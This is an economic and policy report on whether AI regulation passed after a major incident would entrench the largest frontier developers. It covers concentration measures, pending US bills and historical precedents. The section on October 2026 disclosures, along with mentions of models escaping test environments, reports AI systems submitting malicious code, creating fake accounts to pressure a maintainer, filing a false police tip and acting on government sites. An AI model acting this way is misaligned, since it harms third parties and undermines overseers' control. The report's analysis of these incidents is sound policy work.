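# Would regulation after a major AI incident entrench the largest frontier developers?

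## What the question means and how entrenchment is measured

The entrenchment thesis is the claim that strict safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would end up protecting the companies that already lead the field. A large company can pay lawyers, testers and auditors out of existing revenue, but a newcomer has to pay them before it has sold anything, and some newcomers will give up. People who favor regulation worry about this too. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argued that governments should consider licenses for AI, but warned that overbroad restrictions "could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies".

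The thesis is also open to doubt because legislators can exempt small firms, and a disaster can ruin the company that dominated the market before it. The cost of training a leading model may leave only two or three companies whatever legislators do, in which case people would wrongly blame regulation for the concentration.

A major AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm grave enough to change what legislators are willing to pass. The definition depends on political effect rather than deaths or financial losses, so a failed attack on a power grid could qualify, while a slow harm that hurts more people might not. Other industries offer precedents. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) trace the US Federal Aviation Administration to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and note that Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul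 of financial regulation, only after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, rather than one that builds products on another company's model. An incumbent is a firm already among the largest in its market when a rule arrives, and a challenger is a smaller or newer firm trying to reach the frontier. Entrenchment means that a rule leaves the largest firms with a larger or more secure position than they would have had without it. A firm's position can become more secure even if its market share stays the same, because there may be no challenger left who could take that share.

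### Five kinds of rule

After an incident, legislators can choose among disclosure, outside audits, licenses, liability and bans, which affect competition in different ways. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017), a guide for officials who review draft laws, sorts rules into four groups: those that restrict starting or expanding a business, those that affect how firms compete, those that weaken firms' incentive to compete, and those that limit what customers can choose or know. A license belongs in the first group. A disclosure rule, if it works, gives customers more information.

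A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report facts about its models, such as safety plans and accidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of roughly this type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The information may help rivals. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra thought that the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act could help smaller companies understand and compete with established models, but that its documentation and risk-management duties could burden those companies.

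Research on ordinary company accounts is just as mixed. Breuer, in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?*, compared industries in which size thresholds forced different shares of firms to publish their accounts, and found that mandatory reporting increased competition in product markets. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, which also uses European thresholds, found that forced disclosure reduced the number of innovating firms but not an industry's total spending on innovation. Disclosure especially discouraged smaller firms from innovating, and mainly larger firms benefited from reading others' accounts. So even disclosure, the mildest of the five rules, could shift activity toward large companies. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because a safety report reveals different information from a set of accounts.

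An audit rule requires an outsider to check the developer's work. One current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and vary its duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In accounting, the only effect of mandatory audits that Breuer found was a fixed cost that deterred smaller entrants. A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with a firm's output. Testing a model for dangerous abilities probably costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so an AI audit would have a large fixed cost.

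A license is official permission that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model. Smith describes three steps for which a government could require one: assembling a large cluster of chips, training a model on it, and deploying the model. For example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Mark and Scher call this approach approval regulation. In their version, the government controls training, the release of a model's weights (its trained parameters), and access to the model through a programming interface. They base it on aircraft certification, staged drug approval, and nuclear reactor licensing.

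A license differs from an audit because the developer must wait for approval, which can be refused. Competition officials treat this as a difference in kind. The *Checklist for Assessing Impact of Draft Decisions by Public Bodies to Competition*, a Lithuanian government form that draws on the OECD guide, lists a license or permit requirement as a direct effect on market entry.

Under liability rules, a developer pays for harm after its model causes it. Developers don't need permission in advance, and a firm with few users has few chances to cause an expensive accident, so the expected cost tends to grow with the size of the business. Liability can favor small firms, because a company with almost no assets has little to lose in court. That changes if the law also requires every developer to buy insurance in advance, because the premium is then a cost of entry.

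A ban forbids an activity to everyone. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals to prohibit "superintelligence" or to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further improvements. Lorica doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement would mean much without a clear definition. A ban's effect on competition depends on where the limit is set. If the limit is above anything the leader has built, challengers can catch up while the leader stands still. If the limit is below what the leader has built, and the leader may keep what it has, no challenger can lawfully match it. That would be the clearest case of entrenchment, even though the text of the law treats all companies alike.

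### Measuring concentration

Economists usually start with market shares. A concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few firms, such as the top four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms, so large firms get extra weight. It ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

Suppose five firms have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of sales. The largest four have 95 percent, and the HHI is

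40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850.

If the two smallest firms leave and the other three keep their proportions to one another, the leader's share becomes 40/85, or 47.1 percent, because those three had 85 percent of sales between them. The others have 35.3 and 17.6 percent, and the HHI rises to about 3,770. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which falls from 3.5 to 2.7 in this example. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this measure to compare the industries that supply AI developers.

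| Case | Shares (%) | Largest four (%) | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 95 | 2,850 | 3.5 |
| Two smallest leave, others keep their proportions | 47.1, 35.3, 17.6 | 100 | about 3,770 | 2.7 |
| Two smallest leave, leader takes all their sales | 55, 30, 15 | 100 | 4,150 | 2.4 |
| Two smallest merge | 40, 30, 15, 15 | 100 | 2,950 | 3.4 |

The last three rows describe quite different markets. The four-firm ratio is 100 percent in all three, but the HHI differs. A merger of the two smallest firms adds only 100 points to the HHI, because their customers stay with the merged firm. If the two close instead, most of their customers go to the firms that were already biggest, and the HHI rises by about 920 points.

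The US Department of Justice's merger *Guideline 1* classes a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant. A merger that exceeds both thresholds is presumed illegal, but a statute that has the same effect on the market is not.

Measuring entrenchment depends on defining the market correctly. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Methodologies to Measure Market Competition* (2022) gives the example of ten separate markets, each a monopoly, that official statistics group into one industry. The three largest firms then appear to have 30 percent of the industry, which looks competitive. Defining the AI market to include every chatbot and translation tool would similarly hide how few companies can train a frontier model.

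Market shares also describe only one moment. The OECD summary distinguishes them from dynamic measures, such as entry and exit rates and the volatility of firms' ranks, and recommends using several measures together. The entry rate is the number of new firms in a period divided by the number already there, and the exit rate is the same calculation for firms that leave. Persistence is how long the same companies stay on top. A market with the same leader for ten years and a market with a new leader every year can both score 2,850, but only the first has an entrenched leader. At the AI frontier, entry and exit rates fluctuate sharply because one arrival among half a dozen firms is a large percentage change, but single arrivals still matter. Elon Musk founded the developer xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three of a widely used ranking. Korinek and Vipra took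 this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market.

### The counterfactual test

A new rule's effect on market concentration is the difference between concentration with the rule and what concentration would have been at the same date without it. Economists call the unobserved market without the rule the counterfactual. A rise in concentration after the rule does not show that the rule caused it, since concentration might have risen anyway.

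A before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate a rule's effect. Suppose the five-firm market above was going to lose its two smallest firms anyway because they were running out of money. After a new rule, the HHI rises from 2,850 to 3,770, and critics blame the rule even though it had no effect. Now suppose instead that a sixth firm was about to enter and take 10 percent of sales, drawn from the other five in proportion to their size. Without the rule, the HHI would have fallen to about 2,410. If the rule keeps the sixth firm out, the HHI stays at 2,850. The comparison shows no change, but the rule has left the market about 440 points more concentrated than it would have been.

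With AI, the first kind of error is a serious danger. Training a large model has a huge fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little, which favors the developer with the most customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and infer that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. They also describe a feedback loop in which a developer with better models can use them to build its next model sooner. But the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. They forecast a tendency toward concentration even without regulation.

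Concentration can also rise for good reasons. An article in the magazine Works in Progress describes it as an outcome of market processes, not a cause, since it often rises when more productive companies win customers from weaker ones. Akimitsu relays a similar caution from the economist Carl Shapiro, who thinks the important thing is why concentration rose.

The effect of a new rule should be measured against what would have happened after the incident without it, rather than against conditions before the incident. Even if the legislature does nothing, a major incident may lead customers to leave the company responsible, insurers to raise their prices, and investors to stop funding small laboratories.

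Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a mandate by comparing industries it affected to different degrees, as Breuer did. This method doesn't work for frontier AI because there are few firms, and a national license would probably cover all the domestic ones at once. Estimates of a license's effects therefore have to come from other industries or from reasoning about costs.

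### Sales and capability

Market share normally means share of sales, but for AI it is also useful to measure who can build the strongest models, because the two measures can differ. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that the best public models, which came from several companies, were so close that users comparing answers would prefer the top-ranked one to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7 percent of the time, yet OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue. The opposite could also happen, with hundreds of firms selling products that all run on models from two developers.

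Published HHI figures for AI vary widely depending on what the researcher counts. Akimitsu calculated about 1,150 from usage on one platform that routes requests to many models, and about 490 from the number of frontier models each organization produced. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business ties between companies and got the equivalent of 360 for AI models, but notes that revenue shares would probably give a higher number. None of these figures measures who could train the strongest model next year. A count of companies within some distance of the leader may be more useful for that, and the Department of Justice guideline allows a count of significant competitors where shares are hard to measure.

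The distinction also affects what a rule does. Requiring a license before training limits who can acquire capability. If a license is required only before release, a developer without one can't sell its model but could still use it to help build the next. Prices and customer choice depend mainly on sales, while safety and the power that comes with controlling the most capable systems depend more on capability.

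A major incident leads to entrenchment only if several things happen in turn. Legislators have to pass a rule that binds frontier developers, rather than only hold hearings or leave the matter to the courts. The rule has to burden challengers more than incumbents, through its cost or through delay. That extra burden has to be large enough to change whether companies enter or leave a business where chips and staff are already very expensive. Exemptions, foreign competitors, open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) and the incident's damage to the largest firms themselves must not cancel the effect. If all of this happens, fewer companies will build the strongest models than otherwise would have. Market shares do not show whether those companies would take more care or be easier for a government to oversee.

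## What rules a major AI incident would be likely to produce

An incident can't entrench anyone through regulation unless legislators pass a rule, and many alarming events lead to no law. The best-known explanation of why some do is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who made or influenced policy in Washington. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly independently. Officials notice a problem, specialists refine proposals for years even when no one else is interested, and elections and the public mood change for unrelated reasons. A policy window is a short period when someone can attach a proposal to a problem and find enough votes for it. Because the window soon closes, people who already have a draft have a large advantage over people who start writing after the event.

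Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the events that open such windows. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The book compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over liability for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group of experts was pressing for new policy, and less changed after them.

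The American drug law of 1962 shows how much a law passed after an incident can depend on a bill drafted before it. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, mainly because of high prices. By mid-1962 other senators had removed much of what he wanted from his bill. Then, in July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Because of the scandal, there were enough votes to pass a strengthened bill by October, but much of its content came from what Kefauver had already proposed. The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law.

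The same law required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug. Before 1962, they could sell it if the FDA raised no objection within a set time. Several of the AI bills discussed below differ on whether a developer must wait for approval or may proceed unless the regulator objects.

Congress can still fail to pass a law when it has both a disaster to respond to and a bill already drafted. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal for wider background checks won 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60. The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, and the House passed a drilling bill that summer, but the Senate never did. The Interior Department tightened its rules under powers it already had. In 2017, hackers took personal data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made credit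 freezes free but did not pass a general data security law, which members had been proposing for years.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government expanded during the world wars and the Depression and gave back only part of the new power each time, a pattern often called the ratchet effect. For example, the government took control of the railroads in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920, but the law that returned them also required railroads to get federal permission before building new lines, a licensing rule that remained after the emergency ended. There are exceptions, such as the independent counsel law that Congress passed after Watergate and allowed to expire in 1999. Because that law had an expiry date, its supporters needed to win a majority again to keep it.

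### The drafts at hand in late 2026

Congress already had a draft AI bill when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change of mood in Washington to that April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, gave Mythos as her reason for joining Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, on a 45-section discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The two introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, after seven weeks of revision, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the time.

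Rep. Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, linked the bill to an escape that week, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

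The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. The very largest would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that assesses whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

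Under this bill, only the IVO needs a license. To get one, it has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval, and it can lose the license if models it has verified turn out to be poorly controlled. The developer instead registers, publishes and submits to assessment.

The government's main power over a model is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it indefinitely, but must make a new finding each time. A developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The expiry dates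 should make temporary restrictions less likely to become permanent, although repeated renewals could still make a suspension last.

The July text also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit current practice. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which effectively forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock called this "a de facto licensing regime" that gave the company no due process.

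Trahan revised the bill in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer bills and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

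The SAFE AI Act goes further. In an outline published on November 19, its sponsors, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. This comes close to licensing, but the Secretary would have to act to stop a model, as the FDA had to do with new drugs before 1962. The draft would also allow the Commerce Department's AI testing center to limit how fast a developer's capabilities or inputs grow. Applying the same growth limit to every company would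 probably keep the leader ahead.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing requirement, under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does, so an improvised restriction in June may have become the model for a permanent one by December. The sequence resembles the one Higgs describes, in which government powers outlast the crisis that prompted them, though six months is too short to say that this one has.

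In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no text.

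| Draft | Who checks the model | Who needs a license | How the government can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors and IVOs | IVOs | Temporary, renewable emergency order | Overrides many of them |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | IVOs | IVOs | Power to block dangerous models | Leaves them in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators | Nobody | Blocked release or emergency order | Leaves them in place |
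| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developers, before release | Refusal of approval | Leaves them in place |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | In dispute | Unclear without a text | Blocked release, with court review | Overrides state AI laws |

If a serious incident happened in early 2027, the most likely result would be mandatory outside testing combined with a power to stop models, because most of the drafts already contain both. A developer license is less likely, but legislators would no longer have to draft one from scratch. Experience in the states suggests that the stronger bills may struggle to pass. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. But its analysis stopped in June, before OpenAI's disclosure, and covered no period after a grave accident.

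Politics may also shift, since Democrats take control of Congress in January. A weak law could use up the opportunity to pass a stronger one. Hashim (2026) raised this objection, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, to a draft that Anthropic had circulated. New rules would also take time to work. The FRONTIER Act gives existing large developers a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the government would rely mostly on its emergency powers.

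### What is already in force

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Bullock notes that a company can comply with very little, citing xAI's cursory framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, and lets the state's financial regulator write some further rules. Illinois has added outside audits, though Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by going easy on the developers who pay them. None of the three states requires a license.

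The European Union doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing their most capable general-purpose models either. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required them to notify the European Commission of these models, evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. After an incident in Europe, officials could therefore do a lot without a new law, much as the Interior Department did after Deepwater Horizon.

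Federal testing in the United States is officially voluntary. An executive order created a program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models for hacking ability before release. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball classed it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. If Congress later makes such audits compulsory, these companies will already be paying for them, so the new cost will fall mainly on any challenger that the law covers but that stayed outside the agreement. The Fable 5 order also casts doubt on how voluntary the arrangement is for a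 company whose model alarms the government.

### The disclosures of October 2026

Two disclosures in October tested how strongly politicians would respond to AI misbehavior that hurt nobody. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, reported no resulting harm. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

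The sharpest official response came from the Philadelphia police. After one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to their website, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Members of Congress responded in more general terms. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline in November, Jacobs complained that AI developers police themselves even as their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents". Neither named the October cases, and Jacobs's description fits the July escape at least as well.

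It's therefore hard to credit the October disclosures with any particular bill. Demands for binding rules were already strong in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups jointly wrote to the Senate to ask for mandatory standards and audits, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. Schiff was also calling for legislation that month. The October disclosures lacked several features of Birkland's focusing events. They involved no identifiable group of victims, and officials and the public learned of the events months later from the organizations involved. The disclosures probably added to a growing sense of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, uses such "near misses" to argue for government hazard levels and independent examiners inside companies. Thalidomide was also a near miss for most Americans, but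 it moved Congress within months because people could see photographs of injured children abroad.

### Who caused it

So far the evidence mostly concerns leading developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI built the models in the best-documented incidents of 2026. The government's response to Fable 5 targeted only one company. The FRONTIER Act's most demanding duties also apply to leading developers. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said it covers "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spares startups. When a leading developer is to blame for an incident, legislators have a reason to write rules that burden leading developers most, at least until a challenger grows large enough to fall under the same rules.

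An accident at a small lab would have the opposite effect. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a small frontier developer's model, but the developer might never have been audited. Legislators would probably want to require audits of small developers too. Congress would have to pass another law to do this, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Large companies could then argue that everyone should meet the standards they already meet. Senator Schiff had already asked for independent monitors to be "a requirement of all companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Of the possible domestic culprits, a small company that releases its models only through its own servers seems the most likely to prompt audits of other small companies.

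An open-weight disaster is the most likely route to a true license, because a suspension would come too late to stop people who had already downloaded the model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover modified copies, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else with the weights could keep running them. The Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Once legislators had seen an order fail in this way, requiring permission before anyone publishes weights would look like the obvious remedy.

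If the developer is foreign, Congress would probably treat the incident as a trade and national security issue. After the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, members of Congress soon proposed banning its app from government devices, and several states banned it from theirs. In December 2026, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that allegedly reached China through another company, as Hashim and colleagues reported. An accident with a Chinese model would strengthen calls for tighter chip controls and for keeping foreign models out of the American market. It might also weaken the case for licensing American developers, because opponents would say that domestic rules help China catch up. The largest US companies would then face fewer foreign competitors without having to comply with any new rules.

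## Why large firms sometimes support regulation, and what AI developers have asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked Congress for binding rules on the most advanced models. People who believe the entrenchment thesis often cite this as evidence, reasoning that a company is unlikely to ask for a law that would hurt it. Economists have three well-known explanations for why a firm might want regulation, and each implies different supporters and different provisions.

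George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that raises prices is worth a lot to each firm and costs each customer little, so only the firms organize. Politicians supply the rule in return for votes and money. Stigler considered control over entry one of the most valuable things an industry could get this way. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from them.

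In Stigler's account, the conflict is between an industry and everyone else. He even thought small firms would have more influence over a regulator than their market share would give them. An AI law that fit this account would protect existing developers of all sizes from newcomers, and most of the industry would likely support it.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule burdens competitors more and the market price rises by more than the company's own cost per unit. Suppose a rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A leader with 100 million subscribers pays 50 cents for each of them, while a challenger with 5 million pays $10. If the challenger raises its price or gives up, and the leader can then charge $2 more a year without losing subscribers, the leader takes in an extra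 $200 million and gains $150 million after paying for the rule. But if the law exempts the challenger, the leader pays $50 million and gets nothing in return. This account predicts a divided industry, in which the companies that support a rule oppose exemptions for their competitors.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win votes. For moral reasons, Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for the laws, which the bootleggers could not. Yandle's account implies that the commercial interest will be easiest to see in a rule's details. For example, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power plants had to install equipment to remove sulfur even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmental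 groups and producers of high-sulfur coal both supported the requirement.

### Meat and tobacco

The 1906 Meat Inspection Act is a standard example of big business welcoming regulation. Historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest meatpackers favored inspection because it burdened their many small competitors. A federal certificate also helped exporters, since European governments had refused American meat in the 1880s. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged sales in 1906, a government stamp could reassure customers.

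The packers nevertheless fought Senator Albert Beveridge's bill, which would have charged them for inspection and required a date on every can of meat. They defeated both clauses, and the final law paid for inspection with $3 million a year in taxes. The law also exempted slaughterhouses that sold only within their own state, the opposite of what a company trying to burden local butchers would want. But small packers who sold across state lines had to meet the new sanitary standards, so Kolko's argument may be right about them.

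Market shares don't show whether the 1906 Meat Inspection Act entrenched the largest packers. A federal investigation found that the six largest slaughtered about 45 percent of the country's cattle in 1903. The Federal Trade Commission later found that the five largest slaughtered 82 percent in 1916, but that figure is higher at least partly because it counts only cattle slaughtered for interstate trade, which leaves out most local butchers. The commission attributed the packers' power mainly to their control of stockyards, refrigerated rail cars and cold storage, much of which they had before 1906.

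The 2009 tobacco law fits the idea of raising rivals' costs better. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, supported giving the FDA power over tobacco. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest companies, opposed it, and opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's main brand. The law limited advertising, which lesser-known brands need more than well-known ones do. It also required FDA review of new products but exempted products already on the market in February 2007. Public health groups supported the law too, so it had both the public-interest and the commercial supporters that Yandle described.

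Philip Morris still had about half of the market ten years later, as it had in the late 1990s. The law therefore did not visibly increase its share, although it may have made that share more secure. The market did become more concentrated in 2015, but through Reynolds's purchase of Lorillard. The most serious challenge came from Juul's e-cigarettes, which the FDA did not regulate under the law until 2016. Philip Morris's parent company paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul in 2018.

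Lawsuits forced Philip Morris to release internal documents, which also provide rare direct evidence of what the company wanted. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied them in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005) and found that the company hoped regulation would repair its reputation, make it look responsible and improve its position in court. A company could want all of that even if the law had no effect on its competitors.

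### From Altman's license to California's SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then published a blueprint that proposed licenses for "highly capable" models. Axios reported at the time that Microsoft suggested using computing power to decide which models needed a license until someone found a better measure. The blueprint would also have licensed the data centers that run such models. Yandle would look for a commercial interest in a detail like this, because Microsoft was one of the few companies that could expect to own many of these data centers.

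Google and IBM, by contrast, preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, and IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Stability AI, a smaller developer of open models, worried that licensing would let a handful of firms continue research that others could not. Stigler's account would have predicted more agreement among the established companies.

Critics accused the supporters of licensing of trying to protect themselves. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* called the lobbying a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it covers. It added that licensed companies would find it easier to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that his agency managed more than three million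 radio licenses, which he thought had come to protect the license holders' businesses more than the public. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, since two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, while two companies can train similar models.

Paul Barrett of New York University, by contrast, told Axios he expected companies to praise regulation in general and then object to every specific bill. California's SB 1047 was an early test. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Although it did not require a license, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring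 government approval before release would be disastrous.

Elon Musk supported SB 1047, although his company xAI was then a challenger that the bill would have covered. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2026 that he had drafted several alternative structures for the bill, written most of the letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor, Gavin Newsom. He said he had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral, because the big companies hated the bill so much. Newsom vetoed the bill.

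In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled that he too had "mixed feelings" about the bill. He explained that a fixed list of safety requirements can take up nearly all of a company's compliance effort while missing the largest risks. That is a plausible reason to want a lighter law, though it is also convenient for a company that would have had to obey the stricter version.

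### Money against regulation

Much of the industry's political money since then has gone to stopping or limiting state rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It backs candidates who prefer a light national framework to strict state laws. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had applied Yandle's terms to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He described the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from startups and open-source competition. His firm invests in startups, so it has a commercial interest in opposing such protection.

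Anthropic has spent money in favor of regulation, including $20 million given in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported that the company's employees also gave to state politicians while Massachusetts legislators were considering new safety rules. These are individual donations and small by comparison, so they are weak evidence of the company's strategy.

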